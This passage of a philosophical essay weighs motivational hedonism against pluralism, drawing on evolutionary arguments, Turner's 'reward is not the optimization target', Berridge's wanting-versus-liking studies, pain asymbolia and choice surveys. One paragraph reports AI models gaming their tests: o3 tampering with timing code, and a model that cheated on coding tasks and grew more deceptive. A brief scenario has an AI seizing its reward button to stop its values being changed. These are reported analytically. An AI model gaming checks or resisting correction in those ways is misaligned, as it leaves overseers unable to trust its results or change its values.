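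The fourth argument is the strongest. A hedonistic parent helps only because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If she sits up all night with a sick baby and feels worse, and she learns from experience, she may start to doubt this belief, and her desire to help should then weaken. An altruistic parent's desire to help doesn't depend on that belief. Stich points out that one bad night need not have this effect, because the parent may decide that she chose the wrong remedy. But he accepts that evidence or a mistaken theory could undermine the belief, and that a parent who lost it would stop caring for her child except by accident.

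He answers that the mind contains belief-like states that are much harder to change than ordinary beliefs. According to Noam Chomsky, for instance, people speak by following grammatical rules stored in their minds, and a speaker with completely mistaken beliefs about those rules still speaks normally. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were stored similarly, no number of sleepless nights would change it, and the hedonistic parent could be as reliable as the altruistic one.

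Garson replies that this parent would still be slightly less reliable because she has more parts that can fail: a desire for pleasure, the fixed assumption, and the desire to help that follows from them. A mutation might stop the assumption from developing, and even small differences in fitness matter over long periods. But counting parts gives altruism little advantage. A mutation might also stop an altruistic parent's ultimate desire from developing, and the hedonistic parent's desire for pleasure adds little burden if she already needs it to keep herself warm and fed.

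Stich's reply makes hedonism harder to distinguish from altruism, though. Suppose someone offers the parent a pill that would stop her from feeling bad about her child. If she cannot doubt that she will feel bad unless she helps, she won't believe that the pill works, and she will help anyway. She would then behave like an altruist even in the case meant to distinguish hedonists from altruists. A hedonistic parent who is distressed now is easier to identify, because she can be unshakeably sure that helping will relieve her distress and still learn that a pill would relieve it too.

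Our ancestors had no such pill, but they could walk out of earshot of a crying baby. If hedonistic parents did this more often than altruistic ones, natural selection could act on the difference. Sober and Wilson's argument works only if such differences were common, and nobody can now observe whether they were.

Sober and Wilson had argued that psychologists' experiments could not establish altruism, because a hedonist can always say that people helped for an internal reward, such as the good feeling of having helped. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, argues that if such explanations are a problem for the experiments, they are also a problem for Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument for altruism. A hedonist can presumably also invent an internal reward that makes parents reliably care for their children.

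Even if Sober and Wilson are right about parents' motives, pleasure could still maintain those motives. Garson notes that Sober and Wilson assume the competing designs use the same machinery and so need about the same resources to run. That assumption is reasonable for two desires that differ only in content but much less safe for two different ways of strengthening desires, so their argument does not count against reinforcement hedonism.

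### What reward strengthens

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that programs trained with reward will probably not make reward their main aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The choice between the button and the well tests for this preference.

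Turner starts with the example of a man eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the man's brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, the expectation of a good time with his friends, and the movements that take out his wallet. Few of them are about reward. If he had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would become stronger too, and he would move a little closer to being a reward optimizer. Turner therefore thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already make some decisions for the sake of reward.

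He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which does not suggest pleasure, and then asking why the robot would want to press the button. Pressing it would mainly make the robot more likely to press it again. If training has made the robot aim to clear away rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would change this aim and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid the human equivalent for the same reason, since someone who cares about dogs does not want to become someone who cares only about a feeling.

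One objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who aim at fitness. Also, if a program gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. This answers the objection, but it implies that the robots' training did not have to produce a water-scorer any more than it had to produce a reward-scorer.

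Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner notes that a learner using such a method would cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine gave enough reward. But he says the proofs rely on conditions that no real learner meets. For example, they require the learner to try every possible action at least once, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

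Turner accepts that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. So on his account, what a learner ends up wanting depends partly on the order in which it discovers things.

He has also narrowed his claims since 2022. He withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and now says reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not use a model of the world to plan. That matters a good deal here, because both people and the robots in the example do plan.

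### Learners that can predict their reward

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to Turner, mentions a reply by the writer Gwern, who argued that a broad range of learning algorithms do optimize for reward. The clearest case is a planner designed to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. It will press the reward button once it can predict what the button does, even if it has never pressed it before.

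An agent can predict its reward without planning to get it, as the water-scorer does. Similarly, on Byrnes's account of the brain, a learned value can make the thought of water attractive without any forecast of pleasure. So Gwern's reply is strongest for agents built to maximise predicted reward. Whether people are built that way is an open question, though Shenhav thinks they roughly are, except that they maximise expected feeling instead of reward.

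Even a learner not designed to pursue reward might come to do so if it trained on many tasks. Suppose the robots were also rewarded for finding shade and recharging their batteries. The water-scorer would need a separate rule for each task, but the reward-scorer could use one rule for all of them, and every reward would strengthen it. Turner recognises this possibility for programs that learn both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, but he adds that the same training favours programs that simply do the tasks. This possibility makes hedonism about people somewhat more plausible, since people learn from pleasure in nearly everything they do.

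Turner thinks people are partly motivated by pleasure. He expects that most people who had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This supports pluralism at least as much as hedonism, and pizza is a favourable case for the hedonist because people eat it largely for enjoyment. Turner expects reward to be a secondary aim because a learner has to acquire other motives before it can think about reward, but he says he holds this view weakly.

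Some AI models have learned to aim at the measure of success instead of the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make programs faster, it sometimes tampered with the code that timed them. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then also became more deceptive in other situations. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but the increase in deception elsewhere largely disappeared. These results show that training can produce something closer to the reward-scorer than to the water-scorer. But a model that cared only about passing tests would have cheated in the same way, so the results do not establish that the models valued reward itself.

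### Craving as a belief about feelings

In Kaj Sotala's model of motivation, the mind is a collection of subsystems, and one person can resemble both robots. Like Carver and Scheier, he thinks valence is information about how well some set of goals is going, but he adds that one subsystem can use it to control another. He describes a man called Richard, part of whose mind had predicted that people would dislike him if he showed confidence. That part produced unpleasant, self-critical thoughts, which stopped him from acting confidently.

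On this model, a person can respond to such information without treating the feeling as something she has to change. Craving is an extra process that reacts to valence and adds two assumptions: that she must get or get rid of something to be happy or avoid suffering, and that she can do so only by craving. With a sore knee, for instance, she may assume that she cannot be all right until the pain is gone. Sotala thinks both assumptions are false but that craving makes people notice whatever seems to confirm them.

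Sotala gives the example of someone who sees a mistaken comment online and feels an urge to argue. Resisting the urge is uncomfortable, and the discomfort ends when she gives in, so it seems to her that she had to reply. According to Sotala, the craving itself produced most of that discomfort.

Almost any goal can involve craving, other motives or both. A woman may go to the dentist because she cannot bear the thought of bad teeth, or because she thinks healthy teeth are worth an unpleasant hour. In the first case, her desire rests on a belief about what she needs to feel well, which makes it instrumental in Garson's sense. If Sotala is right, hedonism describes craving fairly well but all other motives poorly.

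His evidence includes an experience in an icy shower. His sense of self seemed to disappear for a while, and the cold felt as intense and unpleasant as before, but he felt no need to escape it. He got out because he worried that staying in too long would harm his health. If he described this correctly, displeasure no longer moved him as it usually does, while another motive still did. A hedonist could reply that he was worried about feeling ill later.

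Sotala's model rests largely on reports like this one from people who meditate. He concedes that most research on meditation is low quality, that placebo effects and motivated reasoning could explain a lot, and that introspection is notoriously unreliable.

Some readers have suggested simpler explanations. One is that craving is just unusually strong motivation, since a person can weigh a craving against her other motives. Sotala accepts that a large difference of degree might feel like a difference of kind. Another explanation is that an urge already includes the desire to act on it, so a belief about happiness explains nothing further. Sotala answers that meditators report urges and pains they feel no need to act on, which would be impossible if an urge and the need to act were the same thing.

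That is a reasonable answer if the reports are accurate. But they would show only that displeasure can occur without the need to escape it, not that a belief about happiness normally connects the two. Sotala also allows for cravings too faint to notice, which makes it hard to find motivation that clearly involves no craving.

### The agent or one of its parts

Suppose a smoker craves a cigarette but threw away her pack earlier that day so that she couldn't smoke. Part of her mind is pursuing relief, but she has planned against it. Her craving, or even her smoking, would not show that relief is what she values as a whole person. For the same reason, pressing a reward button does not show that an agent values reward.

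The evidence would be better if the agent chose the button over the well at the first opportunity, while understanding what each would give it, because later presses could be a habit that the reward had strengthened. The agent should also be able to plan for the reward, by finding a new route when someone blocks the old one or by giving up other things to get it. When the button is out of reach, the agent should not take steps to keep itself from pressing it later, as the smoker did with her cigarettes.

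We would also need to know that the agent did not want the reward as a means to something else. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that an AI might try to take control of its reward button simply to stop anyone from changing its values. Such an AI would guard the button and might never press it. Similarly, a student may put on music to make revision more pleasant because that will help her pass the exam.

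An agent that met all these conditions would have an ultimate desire for the signal, but it might have others too. To find out, we could keep the spring available, raise the reward from the button, and see when, if ever, the agent switched to the button. The reward-scorer would switch as soon as the button gave more than 9. The mixed robot would switch only above 45, and the water-scorer would never switch. Motivational hedonism implies that people treat pleasure as the reward-scorer treats reward. The closest real equivalent to the button is an electrode in the brain, though people and animals may press for stimulation that they want but don't enjoy.

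## Wanting without liking, and pain that does not bother

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to have an electrode stimulate certain parts of their brains. Olds called these parts "pleasure centers" and wrote that a hungry rat often ignored food and went on stimulating itself. He assumed that an animal that works so hard for something must enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career arguing against this assumption. He thinks a brain can produce wanting without liking, so that an animal or a person can eagerly pursue something that gives them no pleasure.

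### Measuring liking by faces

Researchers used to judge how much a rat enjoyed a food by how much it ate, how hard it worked for it, or whether it chose it over something else. These all measure wanting, so they could not show whether a rat wanted a food without liking it. Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on the animal seeking anything, and he found one in facial reactions to taste. *Pleasures of the brain* describes how babies smack their lips and rhythmically stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways.

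To measure these reactions in a rat, researchers run a thin tube into its mouth and deliver a small amount of liquid. They film its face from below and count its reactions in slow-motion playback. They score tongue movements and paw licks as liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as disliking. The tube delivers the liquid whether or not the rat wants it, so the method works even in a rat that has stopped eating.

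The reactions seem to track how good a taste is to the animal rather than its chemistry. A weak salt solution can produce the same facial reaction as a weak sugar solution, and the reaction to a given taste changes as the animal gets hungry or full. But the method works only for tastes, and it cannot show whether a rat feels anything. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction rather than conscious pleasure.

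### Too little dopamine and too much

In the 1980s, many neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls thinking of wanting and liking as two aspects of the same thing until his results with rats changed his mind.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, gave 28 rats a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and gave ten others a harmless injection. Most of the rats given the toxin stopped eating, although rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow. The researchers had to feed them by tube, and analysed the twelve that ate nothing on their own throughout the first tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region involved in movement and reward. Three of the eight had lost more than 99 percent both there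 and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

These rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, and more to a stronger solution than to a weaker one. These facial reactions could have been reflexes, since rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the forebrain. So the researchers gave some of the rats without dopamine a new sweet taste and then made them nauseous, repeating this three times in all. The rats came to react to the taste with disgust, which rats with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn to do. Diazepam, a sedative that increases liking reactions in healthy rats, also increased them in the rats without dopamine.

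The evidence is weakest for the three rats with the greatest dopamine losses. One of them made as many liking reactions after the nausea as before, though all three showed more disgust. Diazepam nearly tripled their liking reactions, but with so few animals the difference was not statistically significant. The group of eight gave clearer results, but they still had, on average, about 15 percent of the normal dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and someone could argue that this was enough for normal liking.

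Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with the opposite change, a mutation that leaves about 70 percent more dopamine than usual between neurons. Compared with ordinary mice, they left the start of a runway sooner, paused less often and ran more directly to a sweet reward at the end, but they made no more liking reactions to sugar. They also learned the task in fewer trials, so some of their eagerness may have come from better learning.

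Facial liking reactions can increase even when a taste is already pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that a tiny injection of an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens at least doubles liking reactions to sugar. Stimulating dopamine in the same spot increases rats' desire to eat as much as the opioid does, but leaves their liking reactions unchanged.

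Researchers disagree about whether "wanting" is the right name for what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by John Salamone and colleagues, who found that changing dopamine altered how much effort animals would make for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when they could eat freely. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that even mice unable to make dopamine preferred sugar water to plain water.

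Hedonists can use Salamone's findings to explain the rats that stopped eating. An animal might enjoy food as much as ever but find the effort of getting it more unpleasant, and so stay where it is. The mutant mice might likewise find running less unpleasant. To show that wanting can change without this kind of trade-off, we need a case in which an animal is suddenly drawn to something it has only ever disliked.

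### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, produced such a case in 12 rats. Whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

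After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that make the body react as if it were short of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever came out again, without salt. The rats went to it almost at once, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They paid no more attention than before to the lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels had recovered, most of the attraction disappeared.

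The temporal-difference rule doesn't predict this, because every experience the rats had with the lever should have lowered its stored value. Berridge and his colleagues therefore add a term for the state of the body:

pull of a cue = *r* + log κ + γ*V*(next)

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned, and κ is 1 when its body is in the same state as during training, which makes log κ zero. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −3 and no further reward is expected, so the last term is zero. If κ rises from 1 to 150, its natural logarithm rises to about 5, and the lever's pull changes from −3 to +2 without any new learning. But κ must rise only for salt, since the other two levers became no more attractive, and the equation does not explain how the brain knows which cue the increase applies to. The rats presumably remembered both that the salt lever predicted a salty taste and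 that the taste was nasty.

These rats did not remember enjoying the salt, so memories of pleasure cannot explain why they wanted it. This is a problem for David Williams's hedonic motivation, which depends on how an action felt in the past. But the experiment does not clearly show wanting without liking, because more than 80 percent of the rats made liking reactions toward the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. A hedonist could say that the idea of salt had begun to feel good to them and that this feeling drew them to the lever.

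### What patients said about electrodes

Experiments with electrodes separate wanting from liking more clearly. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the areas where rats will work for stimulation. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as usual. It did not increase their liking reactions to sugar, and if anything it made them react with disgust. Still, the stimulation itself might have been pleasant, and rats cannot report whether it was.

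In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button to control the current. The best-known patient, B-19, was a young man with depression who also used drugs. Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, a practice doctors now recognise as unethical. B-19 pressed the button eagerly, and Heath reported that it gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal.

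Berridge and Kringelbach reread the case and doubt that the stimulation felt very good. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that it did, and the current made him want sex more and want to press the button again without ever satisfying his desire for sex. This reading is plausible, but it relies heavily on what Heath left out, and Heath, who was in the room, thought his patient was feeling pleasure.

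In a more recent study, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression, who usually could not tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change, but said that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral, and planned to go, which he did the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier. The researchers reported that the stimulation produced no liking.

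These anecdotes suggest that current in this area can produce a wish without a noticeable feeling, but they concern only a few ill people, none of whom was pressing a button to get more current. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure. Others relieve pain or anxiety, so a hedonist could easily explain why people want them switched on.

### Drugs that people could not feel

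Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin gave cocaine users a choice between two buttons, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a very low dose of cocaine. The dose had no detectable effect on the users' hearts or blood pressure, and they reported no pleasure or arousal. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying each equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

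This is some of the best evidence against the view that people take drugs only for how they feel. The users thought the cocaine button gave them neither pleasure nor relief, so they could not have been choosing it because they expected either. However, Shenhav could reply that the users had feelings too slight to report. And since the users did not know they preferred one button, it is hard to say that they desired what it delivered. Some learning process may have led them to press it more often without giving them a new goal.

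Robinson and Berridge use findings like these to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people increasingly sensitive to drug cues, so their wanting grows while their liking stays the same or declines. Cues have little effect in settings where people do not expect to get the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, typically do not crave cigarettes until a long flight is nearly over.

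### Testing people with drugs and milkshakes

Studies of dopamine in people mostly agree with the animal work. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic. Suppressing dopamine with drugs reduces how much people say they want cocaine, but not how much they say they like it. Conversely, some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, but they typically do not describe intense pleasure.

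Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) used the facial method with 131 healthy adults, who took a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker, or a placebo. The volunteers could then squeeze a device to earn sweet milk or gentle stroking of the arm, while sensors recorded their facial muscles. Both drugs reduced the effort people made for food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they received something they liked. This fits Berridge's view that pleasure depends more on opioids than on dopamine. But neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards, so the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from effort and facial reactions rather than reported feelings.

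Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) got a different result with music. Their 27 participants enjoyed music more after taking levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and less after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. Their willingness to pay for music changed in the same direction. Two explanations that Berridge and Kringelbach offered for the pleasure of cocaine may apply here too. People may mistake strong wanting for enjoyment, or extra dopamine may lead the brain to release opioids. But if researchers can reinterpret any reported pleasure as wanting, the distinction between wanting and liking becomes hard to test.

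Part of the trouble is how researchers ask people what they want. Eva Pool and colleagues (2016) reviewed the methods in human studies and found that many measured wanting in much the same way as other studies measured liking. They thought expected pleasantness was a major source of confusion. When someone says how much she wants a chocolate, she may be predicting how good it will taste, and Berridge's notion of wanting leaves out that prediction.

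### Whether addicts are after relief

Hedonists have long explained addiction as a search for relief. According to the opponent-process theory, a drug first produces pleasure, and the brain then counteracts it with an unpleasant reaction. With repeated use, this reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, until people take the drug mainly to stop feeling bad. Taking a drug without enjoying it would then be consistent with hedonism, which counts the removal of displeasure as an ultimate aim.

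Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction. Withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild and brief. If relief were the whole explanation, addiction should end when the distress does, but people often relapse months after they have stopped feeling any withdrawal.

A hedonist can answer that craving is itself unpleasant, and that taking the drug makes it stop. This answer can apply even to a person who relapses a year after withdrawal, since she may be trying to end a craving that began that morning. But the hedonist still has to explain the craving. Like Butler's hungry man, the person who relapses can get relief from an urge only if she already has it, and her urge is for the drug. If the craving is unpleasant because she wants the drug and doesn't have it, then her desire for the drug comes before the displeasure.

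Her first desire could still have lost its influence once the discomfort began. We could test this by offering her a pill that would end the craving without giving her the drug. If she wanted only relief, she should be as happy with the pill as with the drug. Many addicts would probably take the pill, but perhaps to keep their jobs or their families, so their choice would not show that they had wanted only relief.

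Garson said that a decisive case against hedonism would be someone who wants a thing while expecting no pleasure from it. Two cases so far come close. The cocaine users expected neither pleasure nor relief from their button, but did not know that they wanted what it gave them. An addict who craves a drug she no longer enjoys knows that she wants it, but she may expect relief. A person who knowingly pursued a drug while expecting neither pleasure nor relief would be a much stronger case.

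### Goals that nobody saw as good

Carruthers thinks such people exist. He sets out his view in *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft he abandoned after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with a paper by Richard Holton and Berridge. One of his examples is his own habit of playing solitaire during breaks from writing. He decides a game will be his last, loses it, and finds himself starting another. By then he is not enjoying the game and does not expect to enjoy winning, and the thought of going back to work does not bother him.

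Carruthers objects to calling an addict's pursuit of a drug a habit, because habits are usually easy to interrupt once we notice them, and interrupting them rarely upsets us. For example, anyone reciting the alphabet can stop halfway through. But an addict who cannot get a drug becomes anxious and frustrated, and if she can't inject it she will snort it instead. Robinson and Berridge also argue against the habit view, pointing out that it takes ingenuity to find money, a dealer and a deal every day.

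Carruthers concludes that wanting without liking is having a goal, much like an intention. People form some goals by imagining their options and choosing the one that seems best, which requires valence. They form others directly, at the sight of something connected with a past reward, without seeing anything good in it. When something blocks a goal, they feel bad. On this account, wanting the drug causes the distress of craving, which is the opposite of what the hedonist says.

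He cites an experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham as evidence that goals can arise this way. People judged a word's meaning when they saw a square and its sound when they saw a diamond. When the other shape had flashed up just before, too briefly to see, they were slower and made more mistakes, and brain areas for the other task became more active. So an unseen cue can start preparing someone for a task, but this brief preparation is very different from wanting heroin.

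The salt rats are a difficulty for this account. Carruthers says that a cue creates a goal because of the value a person or animal has stored from past rewards, and he relies on experiments like Dickinson's, in which a rat kept seeking a drink until it tasted the drink again. The salt lever had never led to anything good, yet the rats approached it at once. Carruthers could say that bodily needs can also create goals directly. Alternatively, as the liking reactions suggest, valence may have been involved after all.

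If Carruthers is right about addicts, motivational hedonism is false. The addict's goal does not rest on a belief that the drug will serve some further desire, so it is ultimate by Garson's definition, and it is not a desire for pleasure or relief. She can also plan how to achieve this goal, so it is hard to attribute it to a mere subsystem, even if she wishes she did not have it. But this would be a modest result for pluralism, because it would show only that people sometimes pursue things like drugs or card games for no good reason, not that they want their friends to recover for the friends' sake.

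It would also limit Carruthers's own claim that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of choice. A goal that arises without valence has to compete somehow with goals that people choose because they feel good to imagine. He explains how such a goal could begin, but says he has not explained why an addict's goal overwhelms all others while his wish to play solitaire is only a nuisance.

### Pleasure that nobody feels

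Hedonists could defend their theory by saying that the cocaine users were pursuing a pleasure they did not feel. Berridge allows for unconscious pleasure. He thinks the brain produces a core liking reaction, which other brain systems may or may not turn into a conscious feeling.

His main human evidence is the fruit-drink experiment he published with Winkielman and Wilbarger in 2005, in which unnoticed happy faces led thirsty people to pour more. The happy faces appeared just before a clearly visible neutral face, which participants had to identify as a man's or a woman's. The happy faces seem to have made the drink more attractive without changing how people felt.

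But it is unclear whether the faces produced liking or wanting. Berridge's *Pleasures of the brain* presents the finding as an affective reaction without feeling, while his 2024 paper with Robinson presents it as unconscious wanting. By Berridge's own standards, pouring a drink measures wanting. The higher ratings of the drink in the second experiment are better evidence of liking, though they were conscious judgements about the taste.

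The experiment shows more about what causes people to drink than about what they are trying to get. A thirsty man may pour a large glass because of a face he did not notice, and still drink it for pleasure. So the result counts against the claim that every influence on choice works through a feeling, but leaves open whether felt pleasure is what people pursue.

Unfelt pleasure does not help hedonism much either. People care about pleasure because of how it feels, so it is hard to see why anyone would want a pleasure she could not feel. If a hedonist defines pleasure as any brain state that makes people pursue things, her theory becomes as trivial as the claim that people do what they want to do.

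### Pain that does not bother people

Pain can also occur without the motivation that normally goes with it. Some patients who take morphine say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Morphine often weakens the pain as well, so these reports are hard to interpret. Pierre Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnosis to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity more clearly. They had people put a hand in painfully hot water and suggested that it would feel either more or less unpleasant. Ratings of unpleasantness changed a good deal, while ratings of intensity stayed about the same.

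The most extreme cases occur in people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a region that processes signals from the body. The patients could recognise pain, but they did not pull away from it or seem upset, and some of them smiled or laughed. They also did not react when someone threatened them with words or gestures.

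The philosopher Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, held that normal pain has several parts, and that these patients still have the sensation but have lost the parts that make pain unpleasant and move people to act. Hedonists can easily accept this, since they think people avoid unpleasantness, and these patients don't feel any. But if the patients have lost only part of pain, it is puzzling that they also don't fear threats such as a raised fist.

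Colin Klein starts from asymbolics' indifference to threats. He thinks they feel normal pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies, so neither a raised fist nor a burn matters to them. Klein regards pain as a command to protect part of the body. A person who does not care about her body can receive this command without being moved by it, just as someone who has left the army can hear an order and ignore it. If Klein is right, pain moves people only because they already care about something other than how they feel.

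David Bain, in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014), agrees with Klein that asymbolics do not care about their bodies, but he thinks this makes their pain no longer unpleasant. If it were still unpleasant, we would expect a patient to want it to stop for that reason alone, even if she did not care about her body. As an evaluativist, Bain holds that a pain is unpleasant when it represents what is happening in the body as bad for the person. An asymbolic does not care what happens to her body, so her pain no longer represents it as bad and is not unpleasant.

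Bain's explanation seems the best of the three for asymbolia, because it covers both the burns and the threats without supposing that people can be indifferent to something they find awful. It fits morphine less well, because patients on morphine usually still care about their bodies. The drug may act more directly on the unpleasantness, as Grahek's account suggests.

On Bain's account, displeasure at an injury depends on caring about one's body. A hedonist would say instead that people care about their bodies because injuries hurt, and that asymbolics ignore threats because they have found that nothing hurts any more. The two explanations predict different behavior in a patient who has not been injured since her stroke. If the hedonist is right, the patient should still flinch at a raised fist, because she has no reason yet to think that the blow will not hurt, whereas if Bain is right,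 she should ignore it from the start.

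## Choices in which feeling good competes with other aims

Most people sometimes choose an option that they expect to feel worse than the alternative, such as taking a job with longer hours or studying on a sunny Sunday. Cabanac's players traded the fun of a game against the discomfort of the cold almost exactly as their ratings predicted, but they had little else at stake. When more is at stake, a pluralist will say that people sometimes want other things more than they want to feel good. A hedonist will look for evidence that they misjudged how the options would feel, or for a pleasure missing from the description of the choice.

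### How an outcome feels and how much people choose it

In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished several meanings of "utility" in economics. An option's decision utility is its weight in a person's choice, which others can infer from what she picks. Its experienced utility is how good or bad it turns out to feel, added up over the moments it lasts. Its predicted utility is how good or bad she expects it to feel.

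Suppose a woman can spend four hours at home or go to her brother's concert. Each hour at home would rate +3 for pleasure, for a total of 12. The concert would mean two hours of driving at −1 and two hours of music at +4, for a total of 6. If she goes, the concert has the higher decision utility, even though staying at home would have the higher experienced utility. She might go because she expects the music to be better than it turns out to be, or because she wants to support her brother regardless of how the evening feels. Or a poster might make her want to go without making her expect any pleasure, much as drug cues make an addict want a drug.

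People often make mistakes about what will please them. According to *Ecological Engineering*, they underestimate how quickly they will get used to good and bad events, and they seem to expect more happiness from a higher income than it brings. The paper concludes that they choose badly insofar as they aim at their own happiness. Hedonists can accept this, because a man who takes a dull job expecting to enjoy it is still pursuing enjoyment.

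So to test hedonism, we have to compare what people choose with the feelings they expect when choosing, not the feelings they later have. Forecasting errors would count against hedonism only if people corrected their forecasts and still made the same choice.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. The surveys described pairs of options and asked people which they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only six.

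The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and the disagreements tended to go in the same direction. In Denver, 12 percent of people said the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the higher-paying one, and only 1 percent did the opposite. Careless answers would probably have produced similar numbers of each. In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

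How often people went against their predictions depended on the decision. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of those who thought one would make them happier chose the other. But when the choice was between following a passion and a more practical career, 35 percent said following the passion would make them happier and chose the practical career.

The researchers also asked the students to compare each pair of options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, fun and their family's happiness. A student's own happiness was by far the best predictor of choices. It explained 38 percent of the variation by itself, compared with 21 percent for the other eleven aspects together and 41 percent for all twelve. Once the researchers accounted for own happiness, the most important other aspects were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness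 and social status. A one-point advantage in happiness had nearly four times as much effect on choice as a one-point advantage in purpose.

The disagreements are more informative than the high rate of agreement. People normally expect to enjoy getting what they want, whatever their reason for wanting it, so the agreement is weak evidence for hedonism.

A hedonist might say that the students gave the answer that sounded responsible because the choice was imaginary, or that they may not have counted relief from money worries as happiness. The psychologist Christopher Hsee, who found similar gaps in earlier studies, regards them as mistakes in which people give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to features that seem rational to care about, such as salary. This explanation does not help the hedonist, because if a salary can influence people more than the pleasure they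 expect from it, then something besides expected pleasure is motivating them, even if they would be wiser to ignore it.

Only 7 percent of the students thought that any of their choices of this kind had been a mistake. Many explained that they had traded their own happiness for that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness for a successful career. They do not seem to have been giving up present happiness for more of it later. Some students had predicted their happiness with life as a whole and others only their happiness in the few minutes after choosing, and both kinds of prediction matched choices about equally well. If the students had been pursuing later happiness, the predictions about their whole lives should have matched better.

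Some of the gap between choice and predicted happiness probably came from the survey itself. When Benjamin and colleagues asked some people only about choice and others only about happiness, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Imprecise answers about happiness could also make other aims look more important than they are, because some of happiness's influence on choice would be attributed to those aims. The researchers surveyed 230 students twice to estimate this imprecision. After correcting for it, they found that purpose, control, family and status still mattered. The results therefore favour pluralism, though people's own happiness usually counts for more than any other aim on the list.

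### Mood and what people do next

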